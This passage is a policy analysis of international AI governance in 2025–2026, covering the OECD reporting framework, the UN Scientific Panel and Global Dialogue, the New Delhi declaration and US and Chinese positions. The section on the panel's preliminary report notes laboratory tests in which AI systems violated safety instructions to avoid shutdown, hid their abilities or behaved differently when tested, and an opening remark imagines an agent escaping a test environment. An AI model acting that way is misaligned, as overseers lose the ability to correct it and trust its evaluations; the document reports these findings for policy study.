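The OECD tracks incidents separately through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The distinction is useful because governments can learn from a near miss, such as an agent that gets out of a test environment before staff stop it. However, the Monitor draws on news coverage, so it would miss such an event if the developer told nobody, and the framework does not oblige the developer to report it.

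### Is voluntary reporting worth having?

The best argument for the framework is that companies take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice, in a period when the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and no forum could agree on compulsory testing. A compulsory questionnaire with detailed questions about dangerous capabilities would produce better information, but the OECD could adopt one only if the United States consented or abstained.

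Reporting can also improve how a company works. To report, the company has to identify who is responsible for each risk, and it may find risks that nobody is responsible for. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that participants described such benefits, including better internal coordination. These participants chose to report, so their accounts probably overstate what a reluctant company would gain.

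Another hope is that voluntary reports will become the basis for law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a blog post by two authors about work at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially. The overlap makes it cheaper for a company to do both, but so far companies mainly benefit by reusing, in their voluntary reports, evidence they had to prepare for the EU. This hope would have better support if a legislature had made the Hiroshima questions compulsory.

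Comparability is a weaker argument for the reports than the OECD suggests, though version 2.0 has made them easier to compare. Tick boxes can show that two companies both test their models before release, but not how thoroughly each tests them. Companies may also resist closer comparison. Bogen and colleagues point out that it could expose gaps in a company's practices, and that participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

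Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports did so substantively, by Jaworski's classification. Most of these companies do not develop AI, and the classification agreed only moderately with human readers on the finer labels, so the figures do not apply directly to the OECD's framework. They do suggest that getting companies to describe a risk is much harder than getting them to mention it.

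Extending the questionnaire to small firms and deployers leaves less room for questions about pathogens or stolen model weights, because the same form has to suit a metro operator as well as OpenAI. The extension is still worthwhile if it helps buyers such as hospitals learn how to supervise their AI systems. Separate questions for each role ease this conflict, provided that those for model developers become more demanding. The OECD has instead emphasised simplicity and wider participation, and its press statement on version 2.0 does not mention severe risks.

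Political support for the framework is also uncertain. By January 2026, 57 countries had joined a group of "friends" of the Hiroshima Process, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian later that year did not mention the process. A company that neglects its next report therefore has little reason to expect its government to complain.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments take good reports into account when buying AI systems, which could give companies a reason to report well without the need for a new treaty. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what it found. Governments could then give more weight to the audited parts, which would encourage developers seeking a contract to allow audits.

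## August 2025 to July 2026: the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The G7 and the OECD designed their questionnaire without China or most developing countries. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that are meant for all 193 member states but have no power over companies. Governments had promised both eleven months earlier in the Global Digital Compact. The Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting on AI governance.

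### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325, sets the mandate of the two bodies. The panel's main task is to write a yearly report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can point out that developers mostly test their own models, but it cannot tell governments to send inspectors. The panel may also publish briefs on single themes and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not entitle it to see unpublished test results or examine a model.

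The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can discuss seven subjects there, including "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight and open models. All seven come under the general aims of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. The only document required from each session is a summary by its two co-chairs.

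Like the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI, this one covers only non-military uses. The panel has therefore concluded that its mandate excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that such use concerns the military domain. Military and non-military misuse are hard to separate in practice, because a state weapons programme and a terrorist group could ask the same model the same questions.

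The resolution provides no new money. The UN Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources". States, companies, foundations and other donors may contribute voluntarily if the contributions are made public. AI developers could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses their products. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* praised the detailed mandates but argued that trust would require predictable resources and protection against conflicts of interest.

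The two bodies could also be short-lived. Panel members serve for three years. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but schedules only two sessions, in 2026 and 2027. The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

### What changed in the drafts

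Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The second revision of their draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dates from June. A third revision followed on 24 June and a fourth on 17 July. Three of the clauses changed as follows:

| Version | Outcome on AI governance | Experts' conflicts of interest | Future of the two bodies |
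|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | A chapter in the review of the Compact | Disclosure encouraged | Assembly "shall" review them |
| Third revision | A General Assembly resolution | Disclosure required | Assembly "may" decide on them |
| Fourth revision | A negotiated declaration | Disclosure required | Assembly "may" decide on them |
| Final text | Consultations on "common understandings" | Disclosure required | Assembly "may" decide on them |

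The planned outcome became more ambitious in the third revision and then weaker in each later version. A General Assembly resolution on AI governance would not have been binding, but every government would have had to take a position on its wording. "Common understandings" are only an input to the later review. But the negotiators made the rule on conflicts of interest stricter over the same weeks.

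They also tightened the exclusion of military AI. The second revision mentioned only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third limited the resolution itself to that domain, and the fourth extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

The drafts do not show who asked for each change, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes one dispute. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The fourth revision did not mention nominations by governments. The final text gives them "due consideration", but the Secretary-General draws up the list. This looks like a compromise, since governments can put forward candidates but do not control who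 is chosen.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, warned that being flexible in the talks did not mean it had compromised on capacity-building. The United States let the text through, although in the same meeting it forced a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

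The US government had openly rejected global governance of AI by the time the Dialogue held a launch meeting in New York on 25 September. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the US government stayed away from the meeting, though Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS called the resolution a "minimum common denominator" outcome that reflected continuing disagreement on substance.

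### Forty experts and two votes against

Secretary-General Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution allowed no more than two from the same country or employer. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. Eight members come from African countries, four times as many as from the United States, so the panel's make-up is very different from the AI industry's.

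The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

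The United States had asked for the vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The first phrase could refer to the panel's members, but the rest of her statement was about the UN's role. Her government had not called a vote six months earlier on the resolution that created both bodies, although it could have.

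Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee. Ukraine's representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such interests when they are nominated and to keep the disclosures up to date. But it does not require the UN to publish them, and it does not specify who decides whether a conflict is serious enough to exclude someone.

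Supporters of the panel also disagreed about its priorities. China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### What the preliminary report found

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They presented the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

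The report describes rapid growth in capabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It also lists weaknesses, such as factual errors, poor performance in many languages and difficulty with complex projects.

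Safeguards have not kept up. Developers restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies the results. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel finds that assurance about AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas independent assessment is normal for medicines and aircraft. Tests also have technical problems, because models may have memorised the answers to public ones, and some may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

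The report's fullest example is cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026, a preview model from Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders used AI in both cases, but attackers could use the same ability to find flaws before anyone fixes them.

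The panel reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The risk grows as developers give agents more freedom to act, and current oversight does not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. The panel gives no probability or date for a serious loss of control. The 2026 safety report judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause one. The two findings are compatible, because a system may lack the ability to escape control even if nobody has a reliable way to control it. The laboratory tests used artificial situations, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

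The panel also examines who controls the technology. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters. US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Companies developed 91% of notable models, so they make most decisions about safeguards and release. At several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market.

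One set of findings connects safety and access, the concerns that had divided governments in earlier UN talks. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Countries where such languages are spoken need more investment in those languages and better safety testing, and each is of limited use without the other. Safety and access do conflict for open-weight models. The panel notes that these models let countries keep sensitive data at home and that no foreign supplier can withdraw them, but that their developers have almost no means of preventing misuse.

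### The evidence dilemma

The panel takes up the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio described in the *International AI Safety Report*. It stresses the risk of waiting, since proof of a danger may come too late to prevent it.

Suppose researchers suspect in August that a new model could help untrained people grow a dangerous virus. They need several months to recruit volunteers, run a safe version of the laboratory work and analyse the results. The panel covers the study in its report the following July, governments discuss it at the Dialogue, and some of them begin to draft a law. By then the developer has probably released a successor. If it published the original model's weights, no law can recall them. At the doubling rates the panel cites, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks three to eight times longer by the next annual report.

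Acting early also has dangers, as the report's employment data illustrate. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. If Denmark had legislated on the basis of the American figures, it might have tried to fix job losses that were not happening there.

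The evidence dilemma could be used to justify almost any precaution, since a lack of evidence never counts against acting. That is a fair objection to using it to defend an expensive or irreversible rule. The objection is weaker against measures whose main purpose is to produce evidence, such as independent tests, incident reports and monitoring of models after release. These would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small, because governments would then know that. The panel describes several such measures as responses to the dilemma, which it considers serious "but not insurmountable".

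It also finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for biological and chemical attacks, but acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the extent of the danger. It adds that evidence on whether existing governance measures work "remains thin".

### Why the panel recommends nothing

The resolution bars the panel from prescribing policy, and the co-chairs defended this limit. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution background paper and meeting summary, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. For example, China and the United States could both use a finding that developers mostly test their own models. If the panel also recommended an international inspectorate, a government that opposed inspections would have a reason to attack the finding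 too.

Guterres was under no such restriction. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that he told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the report. Leaving the advice to him is sensible, because governments can reject it without rejecting the science.

The panel does not keep to it strictly, though. Its report says legal incentives for safer systems are needed and calls a UN-based platform for dialogue with developers "one promising option". It also suggests a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help. These remarks are cautious and perhaps correct, but they are policy advice. An American official who already believed the UN was overreaching could quote the passage on a UN platform as proof.

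### The dispute over independence

A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report left open how the panel understood, secured and demonstrated its independence. They consider independence the source of the panel's value.

According to the report's disclaimer, the members serve in a personal capacity, had full discretion over the content and reached "broad consensus", though none has to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not explain how they settled disagreements, which the United Kingdom had asked them to make public. The list of members at the front of the report gives their countries but not their employers, so it does not show whether any of them work for an AI developer, even though the resolution treats both financial and professional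 interests as possible conflicts.

Protecting the panel from governments and protecting it from companies also require different safeguards. Forbidding ministers to edit a draft would keep out government influence, but wouldn't stop a company from influencing a member whose research depends on the company's computers. The Council on Foreign Relations found that negotiators disagreed much less about the need to protect the panel from large technology companies than about its relationship with governments.

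The speed of the work raises another doubt. The Council points out that the UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts. The AI panel had less than five months, and its report shows signs of haste in places. For example, the summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, while a later chapter uses 1940 for what is evidently the same comparison. Such slips are minor and do not undermine the main findings, many of which other reports support. But the AI panel has to accept some loss of rigour, because if it took six years, it would be describing models that nobody used any more.

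Other critics objected to the report's content. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the report obscures the people behind AI systems, but praises a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) criticizes the UN's wider approach to AI. Fudan University in Shanghai published a much warmer assessment, which called the report's delivery a step from advocacy to implementation and stressed its importance for the Global South.

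### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. All 193 UN members could attend, so some 20 or 30 apparently did not. Far more governments came than had attended Bletchley or signed at Paris.

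The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's remit.

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Her presence was still a small change, since the United States had skipped the launch in September and voted against the panel in February. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the EU, called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

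Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals. According to a United Nations transcript, it wanted countries to use the time before the 2027 session to develop shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Later they could recognise each other's tests and audits. If Kenya accepted a test done in Singapore, for example, a developer would not have to repeat it, and Kenya would not need a large laboratory of its own. Countries could begin this work without agreeing on which results should block a release.

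Before the dialogue in Geneva, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. Two weeks after the dialogue, at a private Brookings meeting, several participants took a "glass-half-full" view of it, and some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract.

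The co-chairs' summary lists four "areas of emerging convergence", reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

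The co-chairs' list of areas of convergence had an item for each of the agenda's four themes except safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It mentions risks in general but not testing, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the panel had presented its findings on all three to the same meeting. The co-chairs may have heard too little agreement to include them, or may have thought a separate item would be contentious. Governments did not negotiate the list, so it records what the co-chairs, two ambassadors, observed and does not commit any government.

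### What governments ranked first

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The result may explain why the summary has so much on investment and so little on severe risks. Companies, academics and campaigners can speak at the Dialogue, but governments decide on its future. The result also supports Renata Dwan's account that many developing countries cared most about access in the Compact negotiations.

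However, a ranking that puts capacity-building above safety does not show that governments consider safety unimportant. If 70 of 100 governments ranked capacity-building first and safety second, and the other 30 did the reverse, the group as a whole would put capacity-building first even though every government had safety in its top two. Most UN members are developing countries, so a single ranking for all governments may also hide a large difference between, say, Norway and Chad.

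The word "safety" is also ambiguous. A children's charity might have chosen it because of harmful chatbots, and a security researcher because of bioweapons, so we cannot tell from the submissions how many respondents wanted action on frontier AI. The two categories also overlap, since a government that wants help setting up a testing institute could put that request in either. The respondents were not a representative sample, because organisations with staff to write about AI policy are more likely to respond. A company can also rank safety first without committing itself to anything, and still oppose compulsory tests.

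### The second session and the limits of the mandate

The panel can give every government the same evidence, which is valuable to those without their own experts. A health or interior minister can use that evidence to question a developer's claims. The Dialogue gives states outside the OECD and the G7 a regular place to respond. Some participants at the Brookings meeting noticed that the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* were already drawing attention to similar risks in different forums.

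But neither body can create obligations or send inspectors. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information service UNRIC, states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The more serious limit is lack of information. The panel found that developers know far more about their models than governments do, and that some tests for hidden dangerous behaviour require deeper access than outsiders normally get. The panel has no right to that access either, since its task is to assess existing research. It can explain the problem to 193 governments, but they would have to solve it through their own laws or a separate agreement.

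The panel planned to issue briefs on single subjects between its annual reports, and published one on AI agents in September 2026. Its next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs will then consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

At the Brookings meeting, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. The resolution does not specify how governments are to agree on the common understandings. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as the Assembly usually does, any government could keep the testing of frontier models out of the common understandings.

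## 2026: New Delhi, the G7 and the rival American and Chinese groupings

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest American explanation for rejecting global governance of AI. He did so in speeches at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 and at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By the time the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, the United States had gathered about two dozen governments into its own group, and China was about to found an organisation in Shanghai.

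### The American case

Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He warned that overregulation would stifle innovation and make it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also said that ideological fixations, including "so-called 'existential risks'", endanger progress.

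Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance "must be local" because countries have different needs. He said governments should regulate particular uses and sectors by updating existing rules, so that companies can predict what the law will require. He saw falling behind as the main danger for developing countries, and said they should adopt the best technology on the market now, without waiting for international rules or trying to build everything themselves. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, a source of abundance that he thinks the world largely abandoned out of fear. He also repeated Vance's argument from Paris that a focus on safety protects dominant companies.

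The argument is strongest on who would run an international regulator. A body with real power over frontier AI would control access to a technology that armies, police forces and censors want, and authoritarian governments would have a say in running it. The administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that Chinese companies had already tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reported. With national rules, a mistake also harms one country and its neighbours can learn from it, but a global rule would leave no country outside it for comparison.

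Local rules work less well against severe risks. India can regulate how its hospitals use a model, but its laws cannot stop someone abroad from attacking those hospitals with a model released in California or Hangzhou. Regulation by sector has a similar gap, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen poses that danger whether its developer sells it to farmers or banks.

Kratsios also described joining international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. This leaves out agreements that could do some good without governments giving up control, such as a promise to warn each other about a dangerous incident. The UN bodies he criticised had no power to centralise anything. He cited the Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear", but it had by then held only a launch meeting, which his government had skipped.

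Other speakers at the Security Council worried about a different kind of centralised control. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". His Algerian counterpart, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat". Panama asked for international regulation of how companies develop and deploy AI. Guterres called for coherent global regulatory frameworks, though much of his speech was about weapons. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that scientists still do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions, and urged governments to exercise substantial oversight.

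Kratsios and Kabba both feared concentrated power, Kratsios in an international body that did not exist and Kabba in the governments and companies that already had it. Kratsios said in his speech that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He offered this as evidence of success, but it also helps to explain Kabba's concern and gives other governments a reason to want a say in how those platforms work.

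### The policy it replaced

The Biden administration treated severe AI risks as a subject for diplomacy. It signed the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, founded a safety institute and drafted the UN's first resolution on AI. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Biden and Trump administrations differ less on access to AI than Kratsios suggested. Biden's "diffusion framework" for AI exports, which Trump repealed, sorted countries into tiers, and Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that it had put them in "a supposed second tier". But Biden's government had also offered help to poorer countries. In September 2024 the State Department and several AI companies announced a partnership on access to AI. Google's share was $120 million for education and training.

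Kratsios offered exports, whereas Biden's officials had combined aid with restrictions. He announced financing from several American agencies and a new World Bank fund, a scheme to include foreign countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps. He also promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure for foreign customers to own and control, but that promise soon ran into difficulty.

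### The New Delhi declaration

The United States signed the summit's declaration, although nothing in Kratsios's speech had suggested that it would. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, with American and Chinese support. The list of signatories published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include Russia, Iran and every member of the G7, including the United Kingdom.

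Press reports give lower numbers because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 88 signatories on the Saturday and 91 three days later. Both totals include the two organisations, so even the first represents 86 countries, compared with 58 in Paris a year earlier.

The declaration is mostly about spreading AI, and it contains little that a government could break. The signatories want affordable access to computing resources, better connectivity, training for workers and officials, and energy-efficient systems. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In "Secure and Trusted AI", the section closest to severe risk, the signatories agree that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise "industry-led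 voluntary measures", policy frameworks that enable innovation, and a shared online collection of testing tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

Comparing the declaration with the Paris statement shows what India's drafters left out:

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Information integrity only | None |
| Earlier summits' safety work | Commended, in one paragraph | Not mentioned |
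| Environment | Sustainability, in the title | Energy efficiency |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI; gender equality | Access and affordability |
| Market concentration | To be avoided | Not mentioned |
| International governance | A priority | Cooperation that respects national sovereignty |
| Signed by the US and the UK | No | Yes |

The drafters removed or softened almost everything the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris. They seem to have finished well before the leaders arrived. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), sent to EU delegations on 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections. It is unclear who asked for the omissions, and India may have wanted most of them anyway, since it had planned the summit around access and development.

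Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even as Washington rejects binding rules and new international bodies. This reading is consistent with everything Kratsios said, but the signature is weak evidence for it because signing required no concessions from the United States.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. It refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining about how the text dealt with global governance and security. The New Delhi text is even vaguer on governance and has only a few general phrases about security, so by the same standard Britain should have refused again. Ministers may have wanted to support India or decided that refusing had achieved nothing, but the signature strengthens the suspicion that Britain was following Washington when it refused in Paris.

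Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). At Seoul, companies had agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. In New Delhi they made new "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", the first of which concerns data on how people use AI and its effect on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data would be useful for labour policy but would not show whether a model can help to make a weapon.

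In India's defence, the summit covered subjects that developing countries had been asking for since the 2024 UN negotiations, and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed its declaration. Safety was also discussed outside the declaration. Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report*, and several panels dealt with how to test models that had become too capable for the available benchmarks. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, where a forum that includes everyone could in principle return to severe risks. Since Seoul, however, the summit texts have included less on those risks even as more signatories have joined.

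### Évian and the two suspended models

In June 2026 the US government took two steps on frontier AI that fit awkwardly with what Kratsios had said in New Delhi. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify what officials should test during those 30 days. Still, unlike regulation by sector, it singles out the most capable models whatever sector they serve.

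The second step was much harsher. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Euronews (2026) described the measure as a block on access by foreign nationals. On either account, the administration had cut other countries off from some American AI after telling them to stop worrying and adopt it. Under Biden's tiers, governments had at least known in advance which restrictions applied to them.

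G7 leaders met at Évian, in the French Alps, three days later. France had invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to a working session on the last day. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) notes that this was only the second time in the group's 52-year history that leaders had formally met business representatives during a summit, after a session with internet companies in 2011. Bitter thinks the guest list also reflected a wish for independence, since every G7 member had a leading AI company present.

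President Macron called for stronger international regulation at the summit, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. But the leaders made their most detailed AI commitments about children, agreeing that chatbots should suit a user's age and that governments should coordinate against AI-generated images of child abuse.

Two further commitments come closer to addressing severe risks. Bitter quotes the leaders as agreeing to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders also asked an existing group of G7 cyber experts to share information "as appropriate" in light of recent developments in frontier models. These commitments go further than anything agreed in New Delhi, but the leaders did not agree on what the evaluations should look for, or on what a government should do if a model fails one.

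The more urgent question for the allies was whether they would keep their access to American models. Macron said he expected progress within weeks, and reports from the session described an American-led coalition of "trusted partners". If Washington decides who qualifies, it could use access to press other countries for stronger safeguards, but also for trade concessions or weaker regulation.

### Pax Silica

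The State Department held a larger meeting in Washington on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, an American-led grouping it launched in December 2025. The grouping aims to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other inputs for AI. Ten new partners joined at the meeting, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

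The United States and 34 others also signed a statement on AI at the summit, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported "pro-innovation regulation", joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and cross-border investment, and hoped to export AI technology together. They mentioned testing only when they called for a "pro-growth" regulatory environment that would free start-ups and other builders to "test, deploy, and scale" their systems. They did not mention any danger from AI or ask anything of frontier developers.

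The omission is a little surprising because Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). At the start of June, Helberg had told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov quotes him as adding that the administration had not yet decided.

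Helberg's remark shows that the American objection is mainly to institutions and general rules, and that Washington might accept cooperation on a defined threat. Cyberattacks are one of the main frontier AI risks, so an agreement on them alone would be worth having. But Helberg wanted partners to identify "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", and that test may be too strict for the other severe risks, given the evidence dilemma Bengio described.

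Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists complaints that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Several experts at the Brookings meeting in July questioned what it had to offer without a public plan, and reported that many of its signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. Three planned State Department grants of $1 million to $50 million would help pay for a system that records where chips and minerals come from so that shipments clear customs faster, starting in Panama. These records might one day help an inspector find out where frontier developers keep their computing power, though the system is not intended for that.

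### China's offer

China's government starts from the claim that AI should belong to everyone. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". On this view, a country that withholds chips or models from others treats them unjustly, and good governance mostly means sharing the technology.

Xi applied this idea in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He traced China's proposals to his Global AI Governance Initiative and the capacity-building resolution China had steered through the General Assembly. He called for open-source AI, common technical standards and a framework based on consensus. He also asked countries to recognise the "important role" of the UN and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", evidently a reference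 to American restrictions. The speech came five weeks after the suspension of Anthropic's models, and even some of America's allies might have agreed with him.
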